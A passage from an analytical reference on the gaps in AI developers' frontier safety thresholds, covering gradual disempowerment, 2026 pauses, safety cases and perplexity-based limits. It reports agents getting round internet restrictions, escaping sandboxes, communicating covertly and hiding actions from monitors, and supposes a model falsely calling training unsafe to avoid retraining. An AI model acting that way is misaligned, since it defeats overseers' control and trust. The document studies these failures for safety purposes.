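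People could still be well off. Their after-tax wages have fallen from $420 billion to $140 billion, but the government could make up the whole difference by paying out its extra $160 billion and raising the tax on capital from 20% to about 27%. The country can easily afford this, but the government has less reason to do it than when it depended on workers.

Both Kulveit and colleagues and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compare such a country to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. The second paper exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a more useful comparison because many of its citizens live comfortably and still have very little say in government. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before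 it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. Today's democracies would also start with strong institutions, but over time most of their citizens would no longer work and pay tax.

In this example the wage share falls by an average of two percentage points a year, and no single year looks like a disaster. The actual share has been falling too. *Modeling Ghost GDP* reports that labour's share of output in the US nonfarm sector was 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This decline alone does not show that AI is responsible.

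### Why no model crosses the line

Suppose the country's leading AI developer had a framework like OpenAI's or Anthropic's and tested every model honestly for those 25 years. None of the tests would have measured the gradual disempowerment. An accounting firm might use a model to replace its junior staff, and a ministry might use the same model to draft regulations. The model itself would be no more dangerous after a thousand offices had adopted it, but workers would have less bargaining power.

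Most of these decisions would also be legal and useful. A hospital that lets AI arrange its appointments may treat more patients, and nobody would want a safety framework to forbid that. The harm comes from the combined effect of these decisions, which no single customer or developer controls. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly observes that in gradual loss of control, no single agent causes a single defining event. Much of the work of managing the risk therefore has to happen after release, as society adopts AI.

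A developer could set a threshold for a model able to do most jobs more cheaply than people. Anthropic's test of whether AI could replace its research staff does this for one profession. But meeting such a threshold would only show that replacement had become possible. Companies might take decades to replace workers, or governments might prevent them from doing so. Companies might also have replaced many workers already, using several weaker models that never met the threshold.

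Companies are unlikely to set such a threshold anyway, because their criteria for choosing which risks to track favour harms that are sudden and easy to measure.

### What society could measure instead

Harm that builds up across many AI systems has to be measured across all of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of popular content that AI produces, and AI's role in making laws and policy. However, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, an April 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux found that there were still no widely accepted measures of how far human decision-making had eroded.

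Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how many decisive coalitions there are, how small they can be, and who is in them. A decisive coalition is a group large enough to settle a decision. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form one. If AI systems take two seats, a single person can win with their support, and if they take three, they can win without any people. The end point of Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single smallest coalition that can decide everything.

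People can lose influence over a committee's decisions even if they keep all five seats. If an AI system picks the three options the committee considers, it has already ruled out the rest. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. It is probably the hardest change to notice, because the votes look the same as before.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does collect regular data, but to assess whether AI is transforming the US economy. It compares recent values of 12 indicators with the range that earlier data would predict. In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". One of the two strong indicators was capital's share of income, which had been rising since well before today's AI.

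Even decisive evidence from this tracker would not show whether people are losing control, because they could remain firmly in charge of an economy that grows explosively or lose control of one that grows slowly. Figures on how many people use AI have a similar weakness. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may be more powerful as a result. The post suggests adding interviews, and tests that send human supervisors decisions they ought to reject. Supervisors who approve everything have lost influence, whatever their job title. A commenter adds that some supervisors notice a problem and still do nothing, for instance because they fear legal liability, so a test of what people notice would miss part of the failure.

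The most direct measurements so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its words unchanged.

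Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations with a serious potential to distort someone's view of reality, made up fewer than one in 1,000. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so that could still be a very large number. Among conversations that users chose to give feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so a company that trained its models on user ratings might make the problem worse.

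This is a long way from measuring whether citizens control their government. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, and mostly measured the potential for harm, but they suggest a link between the two. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams no longer act on their own values, more of the economy's work will drift away from what anyone wants.

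Here is roughly where the proposed measures stood in 2026:

| What to measure | Does anyone measure it? |
|---|---|
| Labour's and capital's shares of income | Yes, but both can change for reasons other than AI |
| AI's own share of the economy | There is no widely accepted measure |
| Who can settle important decisions | Moon and Boudreaux have a method but no regular data |
| Whether human supervisors just approve what AI proposes | Researchers have proposed tests |
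| Harmful dependence in conversations | Sharma and colleagues have, for one company's chatbot |

At least one small independent website, *Tracking AI Influence*, tries to collect such indicators. No government is known to have committed to act when any of them reaches a particular level, so they are not thresholds as safety frameworks use the term.

### Seizing power with AI

A small group could deliberately cause a similar loss of influence, and much faster. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson and colleagues, considers how heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies might use AI to seize power in a country. According to a summary of the report, even dictators now need other people to fight for them and run the government. AI could remove that check, which is also how gradual disempowerment begins. The report identifies three dangers: an AI workforce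 loyal only to leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities such as advanced hacking or weapons design. Thresholds could catch part of this, because testers can measure hacking skill and look for hidden loyalties in a particular model. Anthropic's risk report already considers deliberately engineered misalignment. But a threshold cannot show whether the people giving orders are entitled to give them, and a perfectly obedient model may be the most useful one for a coup.

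### Would halting one developer help?

For the other hazards, a pause at one company can at least stop that company's models from doing harm, but it would do very little against gradual disempowerment. Customers could switch to a competitor, and those who stayed could keep replacing staff with the models they already had. In the tax example, the wage share could keep falling for years after the developer stopped training new models.

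An industry-wide pause would make more sense, because it would give governments time to change tax systems and decide which jobs to reserve for people. A lasting limit on how far AI may exceed people, which OpenAI has proposed, would address the cause more directly. Either would delay real benefits, and the evidence that people are losing influence is still thin. An AI that called for a halt on these grounds in 2026 would be relying mostly on a disputed argument about the future.

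An AI working inside a company might notice, and could usefully report, that managers had approved its last 500 recommendations without changing any, or that the company was about to remove the only person able to overrule it. People can easily check these facts and change course. An AI that judged only by the thresholds would have no reason to mention them, however many companies it worked in.

### The four answers for gradual disempowerment

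1. Does the framework name the hazard? No. OpenAI's two frameworks and Anthropic's policy all leave it out.

2. Does it have a threshold? No, and a threshold on a single model would be a poor fit. It could show that AI was able to replace people, but not that people had lost influence.

3. Can tests show in time that the threshold is met? There is no threshold to test for. Measures for society as a whole are at an early stage, and researchers do not know what level would mean that the loss had become irreversible.

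4. Does meeting it require a stop? No. A stop by one developer would barely slow the process, so the more useful response for now is to warn people while they can still reverse particular decisions.

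## How much a threshold check would have missed

A threshold check would have missed all five hazards that frameworks omit or cover only thinly. The clearest case in 2026 was the group of agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the other four cases, the check would have found nothing even if the evidence had been much stronger.

### Where each case fails

Each row below applies the framework of the company or companies involved. For OpenAI, that means the Preparedness Framework.

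| Case | Named? | Has a threshold? | Can tests show in time that it is met? | Does meeting it require a stop? | Grounds for a halt judgment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | In time for release, but only after staff had begun using the model | Only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Fairly good in early August, before the safeguards were ready |
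| Automated research (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Only under certain competitive conditions | Unclear |
| Agents acting together (OpenAI) | No | No | Nothing to test for | No | Strong by 20 July |
| Misalignment (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Nothing to test for | No | Debatable |
| Internal use (OpenAI and Anthropic) | In part | No | Nothing to test for | No | Weak |
| Persuasion (OpenAI) | No | No | Nothing to test for | No | Weak |
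| Gradual disempowerment (OpenAI and Anthropic) | No | No | Nothing to test for | No | Weak |

Most of these cases fail more than one question, so it is most useful to sort them by the first one they fail. Agents acting together, persuasion and gradual disempowerment fail the first question, because the framework does not name them. Misalignment and internal use are named but have no threshold. Automated research has a threshold, but Anthropic had to rely on a forecast to decide that it had been met. Cyberattacks fail only the last question, since OpenAI could declare the threshold met and carry on. The check does flag the hazard in that case, so it is not strictly a miss, but the result can be much the same.

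### What better drafting could fix

Some frameworks cover risks that others leave out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework omits persuasion, but Google DeepMind has a level for it. Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for misalignment, so OpenAI could write one too.

An AI at OpenAI could fill some gaps by reading both the Preparedness Framework and the company's framework for regulators, where OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices. It would at least find harmful manipulation named, and exploratory tiers for loss of control.

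A company could also easily add the missing duty to stop by writing into its framework that work must halt at a threshold until outsiders have approved its safeguards, though competition discourages such promises. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that cross specified thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

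Rewording thresholds that apply to one model at a time would not fix other failures. Agents acting together, gradual disempowerment and much of the harm from persuasion depend on how many copies of a model are running and what people do with them. A scheming model could also give a false test result, however well a company had defined the threshold.

Internal use falls in between. A company could easily limit which decisions agents may make, but the same model could then meet the rule at one developer and break it at another.

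Redrafting could therefore help considerably with persuasion and somewhat with misalignment, but it would probably not have caught the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may go beyond rewording. In August it said its revised framework would take more account of the environments in which models operate, which is where that attack began.

### Ten decisions to slow down

Another way to judge thresholds is to look at why companies decide to slow down. If thresholds catch most of what worries developers, they should be the reason for most pauses. The table lists ten decisions from 2026 to pause work, delay it or withhold a model. The selection and the labels in the last column are this reference's own. "Incident" means a model did something unauthorised, and "precaution" means the company cited no threshold, incident or alignment test.

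| Date | Decision | Stated reason | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held Mythos-class models back from general release | To strengthen safeguards against hacking | Precaution |
| 20 July | OpenAI disclosed a pause in internal use of a long-horizon model | Problems during internal use | Incident |
| July | OpenAI suspended research use of its most advanced models where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | Incident |
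| 7 August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Threshold |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | Incident and threshold |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that its largest planned training run was on hold | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | Incident and threshold |
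| 20 September | OpenAI stopped one training run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around its internet restrictions | Incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on staying within its permitted scope and on reporting its work | Alignment test |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January | To meet higher safety and security standards first | Precaution |
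| 30 November | Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models | To let safety and security measures keep up | Precaution |

A threshold was the only stated reason for one of the ten and part of the reason for two more. The other seven were three incidents, three precautions and one alignment test.

OpenAI's decision on 7 August to slow Astra is the best example of a threshold working as intended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that it might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking. That is true only if we exclude Anthropic's delay with Mythos, which held up release but not development. Anthropic had no cyber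 threshold to prompt that delay, though OpenAI's framework might have flagged Mythos.

### OpenAI's September pause

The September pause began with the agent that reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address system. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it looked for another way to get online. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Most contained clues from its task, but in four the agent asked how to get further access to the web.

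OpenAI called this "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents and said its training had already correctly penalised the behaviour. It still paused almost everything its most capable models were doing. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the agent had just reached it. This was also the first incident since OpenAI tightened its security after the one involving Hugging Face.

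A capability threshold would not have captured this reason. The evidence about OpenAI's restrictions had changed, but the model could have had exactly the same abilities the day before, when OpenAI believed the restrictions worked.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and several of its defences failed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI found no simple way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

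One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released a corrected version.

The pause can therefore reasonably be counted as a second clear miss for a threshold check. An AI that recommended pausing on 20 September would have relied on a fairly mild incident, but the weaknesses it suspected were real. How well OpenAI fixed them is less certain. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found more flaws in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the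 two organisations had not verified this.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic delayed its next frontier model's pre-training, the first main stage in building it, by at least six weeks. According to Mathur, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. He wanted better protection for the model's weights and more work on alignment before training began. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

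Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training by more than a month came at least two weeks before it declared its automated-research threshold met on 10 November. This makes it less likely that the threshold was the real reason for the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned the decision. Anthropic may have seen the threshold approaching, but it gave a different explanation for the delay.

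Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. This rule does address the danger behind the automated-research threshold. It is not in the table because it is a standing rule for future models, and Amodei presents it as an experiment.

Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The post accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports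 that Amodei called the delays costly. Losing six weeks matters if, as he says, only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

### How far to trust the count

Ten decisions are a small sample, and some of them are closely related. If OpenAI's suspension of research use in July and the two training pauses it announced on 18 August count as one response to the break-in, there are eight decisions, and a threshold played a part in two. The ten are also far from a random sample, since they all come from two companies that chose to announce them, and the list is probably incomplete. Even in a random sample, finding that a threshold played a part in three out of ten decisions would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

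The reasons for the pause are also hard to separate. OpenAI gave two reasons for its two-week training pause in August, but in a September post it described the same pause as a response to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause after the break-in had also delayed Astra's release by some weeks. If OpenAI would have made the same pause without the threshold, the threshold mattered in only one case.

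Sources also give different reasons for OpenAI's pause in September. OpenAI's report attributed it to the agent that reached a chatbot, while *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) connected it with the company's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. Both would count as incidents, so the label stays the same. The label for Anthropic's delays depends almost entirely on what the company said, and calling a delay a "precaution" makes a company look careful.

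A more basic problem with using pauses to measure danger is that companies can pause when there is little danger and carry on when there is a lot. In early July, OpenAI repaired the service its agents had overloaded and restarted the tests, so the moment when a halt would have been most valuable does not appear in the table. The broad pause in September followed an incident that OpenAI considered relatively minor.

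The count probably also understates the effect of thresholds. A threshold that works well gives a developer time to prepare, so the safeguards are ready when the model arrives and nobody has to pause. For example, the biological-weapons thresholds changed what several companies did in 2025, but those changes would not appear in a list of pauses.

### A miss rate with invented numbers

Suppose a framework names 80% of the hazards that warrant a halt judgment. Of those it names, 60% have a threshold, and of those with a threshold, tests give an answer in time for 50%. The check flags 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, or 24% of the hazards. Out of 100:

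| What happens | Number of hazards |
|---|---|
| The framework does not name the hazard | 20 |
| It names the hazard but sets no threshold | 32 |
| It sets a threshold, but tests are too slow or unreliable | 24 |
| The check flags the hazard | 24 |

Together, the three starting figures leave 76% of the hazards unflagged, though none looks disastrous on its own. Perfect tests would raise the share flagged only to 48%, because tests cannot flag a hazard that has no threshold. To flag 90%, the framework would need to reach about 96.5% at each step (0.965³ ≈ 0.90). If only half of the flagged hazards came with a duty to stop, an AI following the rules literally would call for a stop in 12% of cases.

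Each of the three figures is a conditional probability that applies only to the hazards that passed the previous step. If 60% of all hazards had a threshold, that figure would already exclude the hazards the framework doesn't name. Multiplying by 80% would exclude them twice, so the right answer would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

An average miss rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. With ten hazards and a 24% chance of flagging each, the chance of missing all ten is about 6% if the failures are independent (0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). If one cause decides all ten, the chance of missing them all is 76%, although the average miss rate is the same. Real failures seem to have common causes. A model that recognises when it is being tested can spoil several tests at once, and a company whose criteria favour sudden, measurable harms will leave out many slow ones.

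Differences in severity could change the result even more. If each of the 24 flagged hazards would do ten times as much harm as each of the others, the check would cover 76% of the total harm (240 ÷ 316). If each missed hazard were ten times as harmful instead, it would cover 3% (24 ÷ 784). Thresholds exist for biological weapons and major cyberattacks, which are among the gravest dangers, so a simple count of hazards probably understates how much of the harm thresholds cover. But misalignment could be just as grave, and it is much harder to test for.

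### Needless halts

An AI that called for a halt every day would never miss a danger, but people would soon stop listening to it. Comparing it with a threshold check therefore requires counting false alarms as well as misses.

Suppose that an AI makes 1,000 judgments about whether work can continue, and that ten of those situations really do warrant a halt. A threshold check flags 24% of the ten and raises one false alarm. A broader AI flags eight of the ten, but also objects to 5% of the 990 harmless situations:

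| | Dangers flagged | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold check | 2.4 | 7.6 | 1 |
| Broader AI | 8 | 2 | About 50 |

The broader AI has 5.6 fewer misses but about 49 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm (49 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 8.8).

A false alarm does little harm if people only have to check it, but far more if the company stops training for weeks. OpenAI said in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Many projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had to move too, although the company gave it priority. Too much caution can also leave people less safe. Axios reports that OpenAI admitted that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to fix weaknesses in their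 own systems.

Very short stops are easier to justify. The Insider describes Control Room, a system OpenAI has built to cut off a model within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request to the company's frontier research models until it is working again. Some of those interruptions will be needless, but OpenAI has accepted them so that the models never run without a working off switch.

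For longer halts, people disagree mainly about how bad a miss would be, so two people could agree on every number in the table and still choose different AIs. Amodei wants to slow down, but he thinks stopping altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who dismisses warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives".

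## What could supplement thresholds, and what that would cost

The main argument against any standard broader than the thresholds is that it gives an AI more freedom to find its own reasons for calling a halt.

### The case for keeping to the text

An AI with this freedom could be wrong. It might see an agent attacking a server and not know that staff had set up the attack as a test. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and if many of them ran on the same model, thousands might misread the same evidence and object together. Their agreement would be closer to a single opinion than to thousands of independent ones.

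A competitor or an angry employee might also manipulate the AI by planting forged documents that describe a danger that doesn't exist. An AI that judges only by thresholds is harder to fool this way, because the forger has to fake a particular result on a particular test, and staff can run the test again.

The AI could also serve its own ends. To avoid being retrained, for example, it could report that the next training run was unsafe. People would struggle to tell this from an honest warning if the AI cited the same evidence in both cases.

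OpenAI is wary of this kind of freedom for another reason. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue by themselves. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them.

These are strong arguments against letting an AI act on its own judgment of danger, but much weaker arguments against letting it report that judgment. If an AI reports that agents have escaped from a sandbox, staff can check the logs whether or not the framework lists escapes as a hazard. Staff need evidence to check, so a company could ignore any warning that doesn't point to specific records.

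### What happened when Anthropic asked Claude to look

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a small trial of an AI looking beyond the thresholds. Before publication, the company had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment. The model was asked to judge how honest the report was, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model had access to many internal Slack channels, confidential documents and the company's source code, and finished in 24 minutes.

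Claude judged the section an honest account of what Anthropic believed internally, and found no claim that it thought was knowingly false. But it considered one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. The passage relied on a mechanism for excluding data, presumably from training, that had failed several times for a collection of alignment research. This could matter because a model that trains on research about catching misaligned models may learn what its testers look for. Claude also objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and published it.

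The comment about the data mechanism is useful, and a threshold check would not have produced it, because a faulty filter does not meet any threshold. An outsider might also have missed the problem. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas Claude could compare the text with what employees had written to one another.

However, Anthropic had asked Claude to check for candour, not to look for new hazards. None of the criticisms in either article concerns a danger outside the company's existing list. Claude also reviewed only one of the report's three threat models, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes as not exhaustive. Its task excluded the other two, on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons.

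The published evidence is also limited. Claude's review takes up about two pages of a 186-page report, and Anthropic redacted the public version. Readers cannot judge how serious the missing incident was. The reviewer was also one of the two models whose safety the section assessed.

Anthropic could run the exercise again and ask Claude which dangers the report had overlooked. The computing time would cost very little. The bigger drawback is giving Claude access to the documents, because a model with bad aims could use them to learn how the company monitors it.

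### A duty to report anything that looks dangerous

A catch-all duty would require an AI to tell designated people about any evidence of serious danger, whether or not a framework lists that danger. People would then decide what to do. Developers' guidance for their models already contains part of this duty.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction to its Model Spec in October 2026. According to thezvi's summary, the new section says a model should flag evidence of misalignment or weakened oversight, and any disagreement with a decision. It must also cooperate when people try to correct it or shut it down. OpenAI also added a rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. OpenAI therefore wants a model to object openly and then leave the decision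 to people. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company warns that a model which privately decides what society should choose is "substituting its own judgment".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasises character more and rules less, but its position is similar. Anthropic wants Claude to report its own dangerous behaviour and that of other AI systems, even if nobody asks. Claude may argue, suggest alternatives or decline to take part, but it may not use deception or sabotage to get its way, or resist being shut down. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't trust Claude's judgment about when that would be right.

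A model that followed either document could therefore judge that a halt is warranted and report that judgment, but could not enforce it. Both documents give their clearest instructions about misbehaving AI and weakened oversight. They give a model less reason to report a slow loss of human influence, unless it treats its concern as a disagreement.

A single report can lead a developer to stop unauthorized access that no capability test would have found. In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling company exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, which was not public. According to Clubic, someone outside Anthropic alerted the company, which ended the access within 90 minutes.

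The main weakness is that people have limited time to read reports. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents raised one mistaken alarm a year, staff would receive about 575 a week. In August, people at the company read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week. Another AI could sort the reports, but the company would have to trust it to pass on the right ones. A written duty also does not guarantee that models will perform it. According to CNA, OpenAI accepts that its current models do not fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

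### Searching for dangers that nobody has listed

A duty to report covers only what an AI notices. A company can also pay people, or set AI systems, to look for problems without telling them what kind to expect.

Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters show why this is worth doing. The company's February risk report left out the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and staff found the gap only in April. After that, searching was fairly easy. Claude Sonnet 5 went through about 133 million exchanges for the company and flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate safety tests, which left 62 for people to examine closely. They found no clear sign of malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have had either a good or a bad purpose.

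Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other undiscovered problems of this kind. The inference is sensible, but the company cannot tell from it how much longer to keep looking.

The method biologists use to count fish in a lake can give a rough estimate of how many hazards remain unfound. Two teams search for hazards separately. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's hazards. It probably finds about half of all hazards, so the total would be about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams have found 16, so about four would remain.

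The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same hazards. If nine hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 13, and the teams would already have found 13. They might wrongly conclude that none remained. Two copies of one model would be particularly prone to this, and two teams from one company might be too. Outsiders are useful partly because they are likely to overlook different things.

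An open-ended search also never finishes, so a company cannot easily make a release wait for it. The company could limit the search to a set number of hours, but finding nothing in that time would be weak evidence of safety.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Under a threshold, work normally continues until somebody shows that a model is dangerous enough. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so the developer has to show that the work is safe enough before continuing. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. It supports this with smaller claims, perhaps that agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence.

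OpenAI's pause in September was a practical example. An agent had gotten online, which disproved one of the supporting claims, so the company could act without waiting for serious harm.

A safety case can thus catch some hazards that nobody foresaw. OpenAI only needed to have written down that the model could not reach the internet, without predicting how an agent would do so.

But the developer may leave a danger out of the argument, and then the argument contains no claim about that danger that could fail. Anthropic's claim that it has thought through the possible threats well enough has this weakness.

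Deciding how strong the argument should be is also hard. If a case needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77% (0.95⁵). To be 99% sure of all five, the developer would need about 99.8% confidence in each, and nobody can justify that much confidence about whether a model is hiding its aims. A very strict standard would therefore stop almost all work, while a lenient one could let a weak case through.

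The developer usually writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers agree, by the time new models are first in use, on how to "red-team" safety cases (have people try to break the argument). Jurkovic and colleagues did a light version of this for Anthropic. Now that the company has announced deeper access for independent evaluators, they expect different terms in future.

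The drawback is delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI describes its September pause as having "a real competitive cost" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company that takes its safety cases seriously could fall behind one that writes them as a formality.

### A limit based on perplexity

Another option is to write better thresholds. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed shared limits on AI development, measured partly by perplexity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in an essay on 30 November. They want to limit how far AI may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

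Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. For each token, testers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the one that actually came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), where *N* is the number of tokens

Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69. Pachocki's figures are easier to interpret when converted back to probabilities in this way:

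| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki admits he does not know what will appear in the last row, and that "we may not be testing for them today". A limit at 0.70 could still stop development before anyone had identified the danger. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cannot do that, because each concerns a particular kind of harm.

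To go past the first limit, OpenAI thinks a developer should mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. The company now depends heavily on reading models' written reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because models mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He says developers might need, for example, a successor to this kind of monitoring before they continue.

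Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity has weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and as models approach it, a tiny improvement may mean a large gain in ability. Perplexity also doesn't capture progress made after the first stage of training, including step-by-step reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

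Choosing where to set the limit would also be hard. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, who says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If that is right, a limit at 0.70 might stop work too late or forbid a harmless model.

Infocom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a rival proposal, Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and have the power to block their training or release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

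Another candidate, besides perplexity, is the length of tasks that models can complete. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI's existing Critical threshold for self-improvement, one version of which requires progress at five times the normal rate for several months. Seven months at that rate would amount to almost three years of ordinary progress before the threshold took effect. The post suggests halting when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, with an independent body doing the measuring. This limit is easier to understand than perplexity but would be very slow to test. If experts first had to do 50 such tasks for comparison, they would need more than eight years of combined working time.

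### Which supplement would reach each hazard

The five hazards need different supplements, and none of the four covers them all:

| Hazard | Most useful supplement | What it could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acting together | Safety cases | Make the developer state, and show, that its agents cannot communicate | Staff may not connect an odd event with the claim it disproves |
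| Misalignment | Safety cases, with a limit tied to monitoring | Hold back more capable models until people can follow what they are doing | A model that hides its aims well may also defeat tests of the monitoring |
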